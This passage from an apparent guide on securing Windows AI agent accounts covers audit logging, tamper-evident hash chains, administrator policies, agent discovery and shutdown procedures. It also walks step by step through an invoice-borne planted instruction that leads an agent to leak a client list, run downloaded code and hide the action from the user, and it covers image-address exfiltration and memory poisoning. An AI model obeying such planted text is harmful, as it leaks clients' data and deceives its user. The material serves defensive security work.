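The agent's log is also a record of Maria's work. It shows what she asked for, when, and perhaps how she rephrased requests when earlier attempts failed. Under European data protection law, a firm needs a defined purpose for keeping such records and may not keep them longer than that purpose requires. If the firm keeps the log to investigate incidents, it shouldn't also use it to measure how fast she works.

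Tom can reduce the exposure by keeping records at two levels of detail. The general log would record the time, account, operation and file. A separate store would hold prompts and screenshots for perhaps two weeks, and only an investigator could open it, only when an incident requires it. The app could put a fingerprint of each prompt in the general log so an investigator could check that a stored prompt was the original. A fingerprint doesn't hide very short or predictable text, because somebody can compute fingerprints of likely guesses and compare them.

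Detailed records also conflict with Microsoft's principle that administrators should have no special access to somebody else's agent, since they could let Tom read every prompt Maria gives hers. Encrypting the records with a key that Maria and an outside auditor hold could help, but the firm would then depend on them during an urgent investigation.

### Whether actions are distinguishable

Microsoft's first goal for agents is that all their actions should be observable and distinguishable from the user's. The separate SID distinguishes local actions by programs inside an agent session from Maria's, which is an improvement over running the agent under her account.

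"Observable" is a stronger condition, and default Windows settings don't meet it. They don't record the files an agent reads, the programs it starts or its network connections. If the planted instruction had told the agent to upload the client list, Tom would have needed to turn on another category of auditing beforehand to record the connection. That category records the program and the destination address, but not the data sent.

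Some actions also appear under the wrong account. A connector that runs outside the agent's session may use Maria's SID, so the agent's actions appear as hers. Conversely, when a person takes control of an agent's session, as Microsoft's cloud PCs for agents allow, that person's actions appear under the agent's account. An employee could use this to delete a file without being blamed. The viewer software should therefore record every takeover and release, with the person's identity, so that an auditor can tell that person's actions from the agent's.

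### Whether the log is tamper-evident

Microsoft's principles also state that Windows should be able to verify an agent's actions "with a tamper-evident audit log". Windows would compare the agent's own report with an independent record, which would expose an agent that claimed to have moved 40 invoices when it had moved 25. There would also have to be a way to detect later changes to the independent record.

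A common way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash is a fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the input changes. For each record r, the system computes a hash h from that record and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If somebody changes record 500 in a log of 1,000, hashes 500 through 1,000 no longer match.

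An intruder with administrator rights could alter a record in a hash-chained log and recompute every later hash. The chain exposes the change only if the computer had already sent the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't alter it, such as another company's server. If the computer sends a hash every hour, an auditor can detect changes to records more than an hour old, but an intruder who acts faster can still rewrite the most recent ones. Signing each record with a key held in a security chip makes forgery harder, if the intruder can't get the chip to sign false records.

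The ordinary Security log has no such chain. Standard users can't change it, and if an administrator clears it, Windows writes event 1102 to the new log. The log file's checksums detect accidental damage, but anyone who edits the file can recalculate them. In 2017 the Dutch security firm Fox-IT described a leaked US National Security Agency tool that could hide individual records without clearing the log. Fox-IT recovered the records because the tool had left their contents in the file.

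Microsoft does not appear to have announced a tamper-evident log for agents by early December 2026, more than a year after publishing the principle. The problem extends beyond Microsoft. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST, in a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, asked the public how agents could log their actions and intentions in a tamper-proof way, and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation.

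Until Windows has such a log, forwarding the records is the most practical substitute. If Maria's laptop sends each event to a server within seconds, an intruder who later edits the laptop's log leaves a difference between the two copies. The server needs a different administrator password, or an intruder who obtained Tom's could change both copies. Forwarding can't correct a record that was false when it arrived. An agent's log is only as reliable as the program that writes it, so Tom should have the host app write it, outside the agent's control, and he should check important entries against the events that Windows recorded.

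## Administration: policies, inventory and shutting agents off across an organisation

Tom can check permissions and logs by hand on one laptop. Suppose a larger accounting company buys Maria's firm and Tom joins its IT department, which manages 400 laptops. The department has to decide who may use agent accounts, find the agents that staff already run, limit them, review those limits, and shut an agent off on every machine if something goes wrong.

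### Deciding whether to allow agent accounts

In the workspace preview, an administrator made this decision with one switch in the Settings app, "Experimental agentic features". Turning it on let Windows create agent accounts for every user of the device, including other administrators. If Maria and Ana shared a desktop PC, Tom couldn't allow agent accounts for Maria alone.

Microsoft describes the switch as a security feature with no AI capabilities of its own. Turning it off stops Windows from creating separate accounts for agents, but Maria can still install an agent that runs under her own account and has access to everything she does. A company that turns the switch off to keep agents out may end up with the same agents running in employees' own accounts.

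A written ban on agents may not stop employees from using them. In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, cited by Exame, 66% of 1,250 professionals at companies with revenue above $500 million had used AI tools against company policy. The figure covers AI tools of every kind, so the share for agents alone is probably lower.

With 400 laptops, Tom needs a way to set the switch centrally. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced basic agent policies through two channels, starting with Intune in public preview. The channels are Group Policy, which a company's own servers use to configure Windows, and configuration service providers (CSPs), the Windows components that apply settings from a management service such as Intune. By April 2026, Microsoft's CSP reference listed four agent policies.

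| Policy | 0 (default) | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisableAgentWorkspaces | User in control | Force enable | Force disable |
| DisableAgentConnectors | User in control | Force enable | Force disable |
| DisableRemoteAgentConnectors | User in control | Force enable | Force disable |
| AgentConnectorMinimumPolicy | User in control | Restricted | Bypass |

Tom needs to set DisableAgentWorkspaces to 2 to block workspaces, because 1 forces them on. This is easy to get wrong, since 1 switches the feature off in the other policies on that page whose names begin with "Disable". The reference doesn't explain "restricted" or "bypass", so he should test both before using either.

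Like the switch, all four policies applied to a whole device, and they worked only on Insider builds. They didn't work on Windows 11 Pro, which many small firms buy, so Maria's old firm would have had only the switch. It is unclear whether DisableAgentWorkspaces governs the session containers that MXC creates, since Microsoft wrote the policy for the older workspace.

The company could start with a pilot on perhaps ten unshared laptops, for tasks where staff can reverse any mistakes. Intune can assign policies to a group of devices, so the other 390 laptops could stay as they are.

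### Finding the agents already in use

Some of the 400 laptops probably have agents on them before the pilot starts. Microsoft's service for finding them is Agent 365, which combines information from Defender, Intune and Entra. @IT's *MicrosoftがAIエージェント管理で新製品 「野良AI」使用者の特定、ブロックに対応* reported that Agent 365 could find only one local agent, OpenClaw, at its launch on 1 May 2026. A month later, Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) reported that it could find more than 20 types.

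The number had reached 60 by late October, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), summarising a Dark Reading report, reports that Microsoft is extending it to 65. But Tom can control far fewer agents than he can find.

| Control | Agents covered in October and November 2026 | Source |
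|---|---|---|
| Discovery on Windows | 60 types | Digital Matters |
| Management and monitoring in the Microsoft 365 admin centre | 40 | Nair (2026), in *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* |
| Defender's protection while the agent runs | 10 apps and extensions | Burgerhout |
| Intune's limits on folders and network access | 2 at first | Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) |

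The sources may count agents differently. Burgerhout's list, for example, includes Claude Code both as a program and as a code editor extension. But the gap between 60 and 2 is too large for counting methods to explain.

Tom needs to know what an agent can reach as well as its name. IT-Administrator's *Agent 365* describes a map that Microsoft planned to add to Defender from June 2026. The map would show the devices each agent runs on, the connectors on those devices, the identities linked to the agent, and the cloud resources those identities can use. In November, Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) reported that Defender listed Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI and their connectors on staff PCs and Macs.

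Intune's own list of installed apps is narrower. It includes only programs that Windows has registered as ordinary desktop or Store apps, on machines that the company has joined to Entra and enrolled in Intune. It leaves out employees' private laptops, as well as agents that come as editor extensions, packages from npm (a public library of JavaScript software), or single program files that need no installation. Many coding agents come in one of these forms.

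Burgerhout notes that Microsoft's conference material doesn't explain how discovery works or what counts as an agent. Tom could find out by installing the same agent on test laptops as an app, an extension, an npm package and a single file, then checking which installations Agent 365 reports.

All these tools look for agent programs, not agent accounts. A script could list the local accounts on every laptop once a day, but it would miss an account that exists for two minutes between runs. To count short-lived accounts, the department has to collect the Windows events that record their creation. Microsoft's command-line tool `odr.exe` lists the connectors in a laptop's registry of agent tools.

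The cost depends on how much of this the company wants. Digital Matters reports that Microsoft 365 Business plans already include the basic inventory. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, according to IT-Administrator, and each licence covers one person who manages, sponsors or gets help from agents. Licences for 400 employees would cost $6,000 a month, but if only 40 of them use agents, the company might pay $600.

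### Limits on connectors and consent

Windows 11 26H2 gave administrators three new policies for agents but changed little about how agents run. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid found the policies in the templates and reference spreadsheet that Microsoft published with the release. They are among 35 new entries in a list of more than 4,700.

"Configure Agent Connectors" turns connectors on or off. It seems to do the same job as DisableAgentConnectors under a clearer name.

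"Agent Connector Access Policy" specifies which host apps may use which connectors. The administrator lists the permitted pairs in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Without this policy, any host app can connect to any connector once the user consents. Tom could let the invoice app use the invoice reader and the mail connector but not the currency converter. This would also reduce the problem of shared consent, because the currency converter couldn't use folders Maria has opened for the other connectors. The two allowed connectors would still share their permissions with each other.

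"Agent Consent Duration" limits how long a user's consent to an agent's use of a capability remains valid. An administrator can set any period from 1 hour to 8,760 hours (one year), and the default is 720 hours (30 days). Under the default, an agent that Maria uses only once, on 1 March, keeps its consent until 31 March.

A shorter period means more prompts. If Maria uses her agent every working day and it relies on three consents, she would see about 36 prompts a year under the default. With an 8-hour limit, she would see three every morning, or roughly 700 a year, and would probably stop reading them. A short period suits an agent used only occasionally, while the default seems reasonable for daily work in a folder holding only the files the agent needs. It is unclear whether the limit also ends an "Allow always" choice for personal folders.

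### Limits on what a container may reach

When an app uses MXC, its developer decides what the agent may reach. Intune's new agent containment policy lets the company set an upper limit on that access. Tom marks folders as deny, read-only or read-write, and chooses whether the agent may connect to outside addresses or to other programs on the same laptop. He then applies the policy to one agent or to every agent known to use MXC.

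When an agent asks Windows for a container, Windows compares the request with the ceiling. If R is the access the agent requests and C is the access the ceiling allows, Windows grants the request only if:

R ⊆ C

Suppose a coding agent asks to change files in a project folder and to read a folder of access keys that Tom has denied. Windows refuses the request and returns enough information for the agent to ask again without the keys. According to Microsoft's description, Windows doesn't reduce a request to the parts that are allowed. An agent that can't adjust its own request will fail, so Tom should expect some complaints in the first week.

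The ceiling doesn't reduce what the developer requests. If Tom allows the whole Documents folder, an agent may ask for all of it every time.

The ceiling's main weakness for agent accounts is that its initial coverage left out the session containers that give an agent its own account. In November 2026 it applied to process containers, starting with GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Tom therefore has to limit the agent accounts with folder permissions and firewall rules on each laptop.

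The ceiling also applies only to agents that request a container. In June, Microsoft wrote that companies could use Intune "to require MXC isolation". The November guide describes limits on containers that an agent creates, but no setting that forces an agent to create one.

If the company doesn't want an agent at all, Tom can add the app's identifier to a software compliance policy in Intune, which then marks any laptop with that app as noncompliant. Conditional Access, the Entra feature that checks sign-ins against the company's conditions, can then refuse the laptop access to company data. The block applies to the whole laptop, even when the agent isn't running, so Maria could lose access to her email because of a program she tried once in spring. After uninstalling it, she can request a new check immediately, and Tom can write the message that tells her how.

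The identifiers may also go out of date. For a Store app, Tom enters the package's full name, which includes a version number. For an ordinary installer, he enters a product code, which software makers normally change for a major release. Microsoft's guide doesn't explain whether Intune recognises the next version, so Tom should check the rule after each update. He also can't select extensions, npm packages or single-file programs in this preview, so the rule can't cover some of the agents Defender can find.

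Defender can act on the agent itself. Its runtime protection has an Audit mode, which records suspicious behaviour, and a Block mode, which stops it. Tom could use a month in Audit mode to see which legitimate jobs a block would interrupt, but Defender would stop nothing during that month. Burgerhout recommends a similar order for MXC, where a company can watch what an agent does before it enforces limits.

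### Rules written with people in mind

Many of the company's existing security rules name people or groups of people. An agent's account is separate from Maria's and normally doesn't belong to her groups, so these rules may not cover it. The gaps below are inferences from documented facts. Microsoft has not documented any of them as faults, and the department should test them.

| Existing rule | Documented fact | Likely gap |
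|---|---|---|
| Settings assigned to Maria | An agent account has its own registry settings | Her restrictions don't apply in the agent's session |
| Data-loss rules for the bookkeepers | Microsoft announced separate data protections for coding agents in June 2026 | The agent can send a file that Maria couldn't |
| Behaviour baselines | A new account has a new SID | Monitoring software has no earlier activity to compare |
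| Reviews of accounts in Entra | A local agent account exists only on the laptop | The reviewer never sees it |
| Alerts on new local accounts | An app can create an account for every command | An intruder's account looks like one more agent |

Browser restrictions are an example of the first gap. If Tom blocks file-sharing sites for the bookkeepers as a user setting, Windows stores the block in Maria's part of the registry. When the agent opens the same browser under its own account, the browser reads the agent's part, which has no block. Tom can assign the restriction to the device instead, so that it covers every account on the laptop. That includes his own when he signs in to repair something, which may be inconvenient.

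The leftover Intune profiles show that some management software reacts to agent accounts, so Tom can't assume that no user rule applies to them. He could test a rule by starting an agent session on a spare laptop and trying something the rule forbids Maria to do.

Data-loss rules scan for confidential content, such as card numbers, leaving the company. A rule for every account on the device should cover the agent, but a rule for the Bookkeepers group may not. Help Net Security reported in June that Microsoft Purview would add data-theft protections for coding agents including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, initially in preview. Those protections cover named products, not agent accounts in general. Administrators can use a file of invented card numbers to test whether a rule works in an agent's session.

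Monitoring software often records an account's usual activity and reports departures from it. If Maria usually opens 50 files a day and suddenly opens 4,000, somebody gets an alert. An account that Windows created a minute ago has no past activity to compare against. The department could compare the agent with earlier runs of the same host app, but the software needs a record of which app each account served.

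A periodic review of accounts usually starts with the company directory, where a manager confirms that each person still needs access. Tom could include agents in the review by listing each one's owner, purpose, folders, connectors and last use. If nobody claimed an agent within two weeks, he would remove its access. For agents that do have an Entra identity, *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025) records Microsoft's guidance to review the existing identities and, if a company doesn't want them, to block the creation of new ones.

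Alerts on new local accounts may need the most attention. Intruders sometimes create a local account so they can return, and many companies treat an unexpected one as a warning. If 40 laptops each create 20 agent accounts a day, the department gets 800 alerts, and somebody will be tempted to switch them off. It would be safer to suppress an alert only if the host app's log contains a matching request, and to investigate the rest.

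### Available and promised controls

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft published a post on Windows security at Ignite. Noureen reports that it combined governance controls for agents with general protections, such as baseline settings that she describes as available in preview. Burgerhout says they are in private preview, which most companies can't join.

| Control | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
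| Agent policies in Windows 11 26H2 | Released with the update from 29 September |
| Discovery of local agents | Available on Windows; in preview on macOS as of October |
| Defender's Audit and Block modes for local agents | Generally available on Windows with Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 |
| Software compliance policy | Public preview |
| Intune's ceiling on process containers | "Rolling out" for supported agents |
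| Risk view of each agent | Preview |
| Automatic changes to an agent's access as its risk rises | Announced in October without a release date |
| Intune's ceiling on session containers | Not in the initial coverage |

Sources described the release status of even a single feature differently. Microsoft (2026) wrote in *What's new in Microsoft Intune at Ignite* that the MXC policies were rolling out, Burgerhout listed them as a preview, and Nair called them a private preview later that month in an article on the containment policies. Part of the confusion may arise because Microsoft releases each Intune update to a few customer data centres first, so one company can have a feature days or weeks before another. Tom should check his own company's Intune console before he promises anybody a control.

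Microsoft announced the risk controls on 19 October, and Digital Matters describes how they are meant to work. Each agent gets a risk score that rises when its behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the system can make the agent's access to data read-only, restrict which data and networks it can use, end temporary access early, or require a person to approve important actions.

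These graded responses would be better than cutting off a whole laptop. If Maria's agent started opening payroll files, the system could limit the agent and leave her own access alone, as Microsoft promised again in November. But it is hard to judge intent from activity. An invoice agent may legitimately open three times as many files as usual at the end of a quarter, and a score based on volume would stop it on the company's busiest day. Microsoft does not appear to have published figures on how often the scores are wrong.

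The responses also depend on the agent having an identity that Entra can recognise, and Entra support for local agents still seemed unfinished in December. Conditional Access can refuse an agent's sign-in to a company service, but it can't remove an agent's SID from the permissions of a folder on Maria's laptop. Price may determine whether smaller organisations use these features. According to Digital Matters, they require either the Microsoft 365 E7 package, at $99 per user per month, or the Agent 365 add-on together with Defender for Endpoint Plan 2.

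### Whether administrators should have special access

All these controls give Tom more power over Maria's agent, but Microsoft's fifth principle for agents would give special access only to the agent's owner, Maria.

Maria has good reasons to want this. She may ask her agent to draft a letter about a medical appointment or a complaint about her manager, and she may phrase these requests more freely than she would an email. She may also have delegated authority to her agent. If Tom could give it instructions, he could have it send a message in her name, and the message would be recorded as hers. An intruder who stole Tom's password could do the same with the agents of all 400 employees.

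The company's reasons are just as serious. It owns the laptops and has to answer to its clients if their bank details leak. Maria may be on holiday when her agent starts deleting invoices. She may also be under investigation for using an agent to copy the client list before joining a competitor. If she were the only person who could open the agent's records, she could block the inquiry.

The company can avoid much of the conflict by treating stopping an agent, reading its records and giving it instructions as separate powers. Tom can stop an agent or restrict the folders it can access without reading any prompts, so Maria's privacy is no reason to prevent him from doing so at any time. He hardly ever has a good reason to instruct her agent as if he were Maria, and the company can forbid that outright.

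Access to the records is harder to settle, because investigators sometimes need them, but a general right to read them would let a curious administrator follow a colleague's thoughts all day. The company could require someone outside IT to approve each case as a second person, restrict the search to the incident, record who opened what, and tell Maria afterwards unless that would spoil the investigation. In some countries, employment law or an agreement with staff representatives will set stricter conditions.

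Windows doesn't enforce any such division. An administrator can take over the agent's files, and can normally also reset a local account's password and sign in with it. Windows would then log his actions under the agent's SID. By default the reset leaves event 4724 in the Security log, so a copy of the log on a server that Tom doesn't control would show that he reset the password. Microsoft has not announced a way to keep administrators out altogether. That would probably need encryption with keys they can't obtain.

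As worded, the principle fits a family PC better than a company laptop. At home, the administrator may be a parent or partner with no duty to investigate. In a company, it may also be unclear who the owner is. If three bookkeepers share an agent that runs on a nightly timer, it acts for the company more than for any of them, so their claim to keep its records private is weaker than Maria's claim to keep private the records of an assistant that only she talks to.

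### Shutting an agent off

Suppose Defender reports that Maria's invoice agent is uploading files to an unknown address, and that 30 other laptops have the same app. Tom can block the agent in several places, but no single block shuts everything off.

| Action | Program already running | Files on the laptop | Company services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the agent's Entra identity | Continues | Still open to the agent | No new sign-ins; existing tokens may work until they expire |
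| Disable only the agent's Entra user account | Continues | Still open to the agent | The agent's identity can still get tokens |
| Mark the laptop as noncompliant | Continues | Still open to the agent | Closed to the laptop, including Maria |
| Stop the agent's program | Ends | Permissions remain | Tokens and passwords remain valid |
| Delete the local agent account | Tom must end it separately | Permissions no longer work for new programs | Any Entra identity remains |

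Most of these cells follow from how Windows and Entra handle accounts generally. Microsoft has not publicly described what happens to an agent session when an administrator blocks the agent centrally.

Microsoft's guidance of November 2025 was to use a Conditional Access policy to stop agents with Entra identities from signing in. The policy applies when an agent requests a token. A token the agent already has usually lasts about an hour, though some Microsoft services can reject it sooner.

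An agent may have two linked records in Entra, an identity and a user account, and Tom has to disable the right one. The user account gives the agent a mailbox and a presence in Teams. Rencore's *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365* warns that if an administrator disables only the user account, the identity can still get tokens and use permissions the company has granted to the application. Rencore, which sells software for governing Microsoft services, calls such an agent "half-decommissioned". It would look switched off to a colleague because it no longer answers messages.

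Maria's agent probably has only a local account, so Tom has no agent identity to block in Entra and has to act on the laptop. @IT reported in May that Defender could stop a running coding agent and raise an alert if the agent showed signs of data theft, though the feature was then in preview. For an agent not on Defender's list, Tom could send a script through Intune that ends the agent's session and removes the host app. Disabling only the agent account wouldn't end an open session, and the host app could get a new account from Windows a second later.

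A laptop also has to be online to receive the instruction. If Maria is on a train without a connection, the agent can keep changing local files until she reconnects. Somebody should phone her and ask her to close the app.

Stored consent may remain after an app is removed, though Microsoft does not appear to have documented whether it does. Consent lasts 720 hours by default, so if Tom removes the invoice app and Maria reinstalls it a week later, her earlier consent could still be valid for another three weeks. Tom can set the agent to "Never allow" in Settings, or use the connector access policy to deny the host app its connectors on every laptop.

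Folder permissions also survive unless Tom removes them or deletes the account they refer to. If the host app keeps a log, it may show which files the agent uploaded, and therefore which clients the company has to inform.

Credentials need the most work, because a password remains valid wherever the agent has sent it. Tom must list every credential the agent could have read, such as access keys in its environment variables, passwords in shared documents and logins for websites where someone signed in during the agent's session. Then he changes each password or key at the service that issued it. If the agent used a token that Maria delegated, he also withdraws the app's permission in her account. Ending all of Maria's sign-ins would be quicker, but she would have to sign in again everywhere.

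The order of these steps affects both the damage and the evidence. For an agent that is uploading files, this sequence would work:

1. Cut the laptop off from the network, which stops the upload and interrupts Maria's work as well.
2. End the agent's session and stop the host app.
3. Block any Entra identity, and change the passwords and keys the agent could have read.
4. Copy the agent's profile and the logs to a protected place.
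5. Remove the folder permissions and delete the local account.

If Tom deleted the account first, he might lose the agent's working files, which could show what it uploaded. For a harmless fault, such as an agent that sorts invoices into the wrong folder, he can skip the network step and let Maria keep working.

The department should rehearse the sequence on a test laptop and time it. If 20 minutes pass between the alert and the end of the agent's session, an agent that uploads one file a second will have sent 1,200 files. Tom can shorten the delay by letting Defender block the behaviour automatically, but then a false alarm can stop an agent while it is processing the payroll.

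## Attacks and errors that a separate account does not stop

A separate account limits what an agent can access, but the agent can still do as much harm as before with anything it can access, whether an attacker misleads it or it makes an ordinary mistake. For example, if Maria has shared 1,200 files with an agent, it might not break any Windows rule by uploading them all in 20 minutes. Windows opens each file because it finds the agent's SID in the file's ACL, and the ACL doesn't restrict where the contents go next.

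### A planted instruction, step by step

Suppose Maria's agent works in its own session and can read and change everything in her Documents folder, including the client list. A supplier's invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to collect the client list and any saved passwords, send them to a web address, then download and run a program from that address.

| Step | Does the separate account help? |
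|---|---|
| Maria saves the invoice in Documents | No. The file arrives through her own email |
| The agent reads the invoice | No. Reading invoices is its job |
| The model takes the hidden text for an instruction | No. This happens inside the model, where Windows checks nothing |
| The agent opens the client list | No. Maria shared the whole folder |
| The agent looks for passwords in Maria's browser profile | Yes. Its SID isn't in that folder's ACL |
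| The agent uploads the client list | No. The account can use the internet |
| The agent downloads and runs the program | Partly. The program has only the agent's rights |
| The program alters a spreadsheet in Documents | No. The agent may change files there |

The separate account protects the passwords and confines the program, which would not happen if the agent ran under Maria's account. It does not stop the client list from being leaked. According to Microsoft's pre-release documentation, contained connectors can access the internet. They need consent to access the user's files, but the documentation gives no such condition for internet access.

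In June 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, used the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, text from strangers, and a way to send data out. An invoice agent with access to Documents and the internet has all three, whichever account it runs under. Removing any one of them would prevent an attacker from using the agent to steal private data.

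The downloaded program can still do damage from the agent's account. It can't read Maria's profile, but it can use her processor and network connection, for example to look for poorly protected devices in the office. An app that creates a new account for each command would normally remove the program within minutes, but if the app keeps the same account for a week, the program can keep running for that long.

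### Closing the route out

Other vendors block network access by default. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes this default for commands run by Codex, its coding agent. The commands can read most of what the user can read, including configuration files that may hold access keys, but they can't upload any of it directly. By contrast, a connector in a Windows agent session starts with access to few of the user's files but with an open network connection. OpenAI's choice also has a drawback, because Codex can't download the libraries a project needs until the user allows it.

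Developers can also block outgoing connections in MXC. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) includes a short policy for the October release that lets a command read one folder and denies every outgoing connection. It advises developers to allow only the destinations a task needs and to check the network rules for the container type they use, because not all types enforce a policy in the same way.

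In the June 2026 code, network limits differed by container type. Holmwood found that process containers could use Windows Firewall rules tied to the container's own SID. Where MXC relied on a proxy instead, a program could bypass the filter by ignoring the proxy setting and opening its own connection. For session containers, the options that MXC passed to Windows with each command included no network rule, so any limit had to be set elsewhere.

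Tom could write his own firewall rule for the agent account, but the app may create a new account for the next command, and the rule would not cover it. A folder denial that names the account has the same weakness.

A list of permitted destinations also leaves gaps. If the list includes a file-storage service, the planted instruction can make the agent upload the client list to the attacker's account on that service. The agent can also put client names into the address of an image in its reply to Maria. If the host app loads images automatically, it sends the names out from Maria's own session, where the limits on the agent don't apply. The developer has to prevent this in the host app.

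### Files that carry an attack back to the user

The agent receives Maria's documents through a shared folder and returns its work the same way. Maria then opens that work with her own account's rights.

In an example from OpenAI, Codex could insert malicious code into a locally installed copy of Prettier, a tool that formats source code, without exceeding its permissions. If the programmer's editor runs Prettier on every save, saving a file would run the malicious code outside Codex's sandbox. The change might not appear in the usual list of modified files, because programmers often leave the folder that holds such tools out of that list.

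Maria's equivalent would be a spreadsheet with a macro, a small program stored inside the document. Office normally blocks macros in files from the internet, which it recognises by a mark that browsers and mail programs attach. A file that a script writes on the laptop may not have this mark. Excel might then show Maria only its milder warning for local files, and she would expect to trust a document she had asked for.

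Codex reduces the risk by making a few sensitive folders read-only, even inside the project. These include the folder for its own settings and the one where Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, keeps scripts that run automatically. Maria could accept only file types that can't contain macros, such as .xlsx and .csv. She could also have the agent write to a separate output folder, and she should treat the files there as cautiously as files she downloads.

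### Harm done through online services

Some of the most expensive mistakes would not affect Maria's files. If her agent can sign in to the firm's online accounting service, a planted instruction could make it replace a supplier's bank details there. The laptop's ACLs don't apply to that change. According to CodeReport Global, a sandbox can't determine whether a signed-in identity is allowed to alter something on a remote service. The service has to check the permissions of the identity the agent uses.

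OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own machines and connect to their email, files and online services. TechRadar's *The hidden risks behind Microsoft’s OpenClaw* reports that Microsoft's security researchers warned it is "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". OpenClaw keeps its sign-ins between tasks and can install new skills from public sources. According to the researchers, data can leak through normal requests made with legitimate permissions, without any recognisable malware, and security software doesn't automatically block a request that uses approved credentials.

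They also warned that what the agent reads can change its stored memory and settings, and so influence later tasks. For example, a sentence in Monday's invoice might affect a payment on Friday. Removing the agent's account clears the memory only if it was stored there. If the host app stores it in Maria's profile or online, the agent will still have the misleading information when it runs in a new account.

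Microsoft advises anyone who still wants to test OpenClaw to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate device, with no primary work accounts and with credentials created for the purpose. It doesn't suggest a separate Windows account. Help Net Security reported that by June 2026 OpenClaw used MXC to secure two of its components, but this doesn't limit what OpenClaw can do in the online accounts it is signed in to.

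### How often attacks succeed

Microsoft does not appear to have published a success rate for attacks on agents in a Windows agent session. The nearest evidence comes from tests of the models themselves.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report on the model's tests and risks) gives success rates for an automated attacker that revises its planted text after each failure. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. In 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. No attacks succeeded in a coding environment.

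Coding agents mostly run in the user's session, inside process containers. A separate session suits agents that operate application windows, which in these tests were much easier to mislead than coding agents. The agents that most need a separate account may therefore also be the most likely to misuse whatever it can reach.

The figures also show how uneven the risk is. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded everywhere within 25 attempts:

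1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁵ ≈ 99%

Yet after 200 attempts, the attacks had still not succeeded in about a fifth of the scenarios. Some tasks were evidently easy to subvert and others very hard, so an average is a poor guide to how vulnerable Maria's invoice agent is.

Manual attacks succeeded less often in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and computer use. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer, which partly explains the lower rates. It also means that Maria can't rely on the agent's final answer to find out whether something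 went wrong.

These rates are an improvement on 2025, though the tests are too different for a precise comparison. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) used 864 test cases that combined websites with a desktop operating system. Attacks succeeded in 42.9% of them against an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator. *OS-Harm* (2025) gave agents 150 desktop tasks and found them fairly vulnerable even to simple planted text that didn't adapt to the model. All the models in these tests have successors, which may resist attacks better.

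Even a low rate adds up. If an agent follows 0.5% of planted instructions and an attacker sends 100 of them, the chance that at least one works is about 39%, assuming that the attempts are independent. The expected loss depends on three quantities:

expected loss = n × p × L

Here n is the number of planted instructions the agent reads, p is the share it follows, and L is the average damage from each one it follows. A separate account reduces L. Better models reduce p, and Maria can reduce n by keeping documents sent by strangers away from an agent that has access to confidential files.

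### Mistakes inside a permitted folder

An agent can destroy work without any attacker. Microsoft acknowledges on its support page that models may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs. According to IlSoftware.it, a misinterpreted instruction can turn a routine task into a security problem, as can a malicious document.

Suppose Maria asks her agent to clear out last year's drafts. The agent finds a folder called Drafts 2025 and deletes it, although the folder also holds the only copies of six signed contracts. The agent has permission to delete files there, so Windows allows the deletion. The log may show which account deleted the contracts, but it can't be used to restore them.

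Maria might look in the Recycle Bin and find nothing. A script normally deletes files without using the bin. If the agent deletes the folder through File Explorer instead, the contracts go into the agent's bin, not Maria's, because Windows keeps a separate bin for each SID. Tom could recover them with administrator rights if he thinks to look there before somebody cleans up the drive.

The synchronisation service copies the deletion to the cloud and to Maria's other devices, so a synchronised folder isn't a backup by itself. But OneDrive for work accounts keeps deleted files for 93 days by default, so she could still restore the contracts if she noticed they were gone within that time.

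The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Many external drives use the exFAT format, which has no ACLs, so any account on the laptop can change the files on them. If Maria leaves such a drive plugged in, an agent that deletes the originals can delete the copies too. She could disconnect it between backups, or use a backup service that the agent can't sign in to and that keeps several earlier versions.

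Wrong results are harder to catch than missing files. If the agent misreads €1,250 as €12,500 and enters it in a spreadsheet, the file opens normally and every later backup contains the error. The agent may repeat the misreading when it checks its own work. It would be safer for Maria to compare the spreadsheet's total with a figure from another source, such as the supplier's monthly statement, before anyone pays.

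Developers can limit the harm from many mistakes by choosing actions that people can reverse. The invoice agent could move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, and save emails as drafts instead of sending them. A payment can't be held back once the bank has sent it, so Maria needs to approve each one, however reliable the agent has been. These measures also limit the damage from a planted instruction, if the agent can't empty the holding folder or send the drafts itself.

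### The kernel that both accounts share

Everything so far assumes that Windows correctly enforces the boundary between the two accounts. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this boundary and runs with full rights over the machine. Maria's programs and the agent's programs rely on the same kernel.

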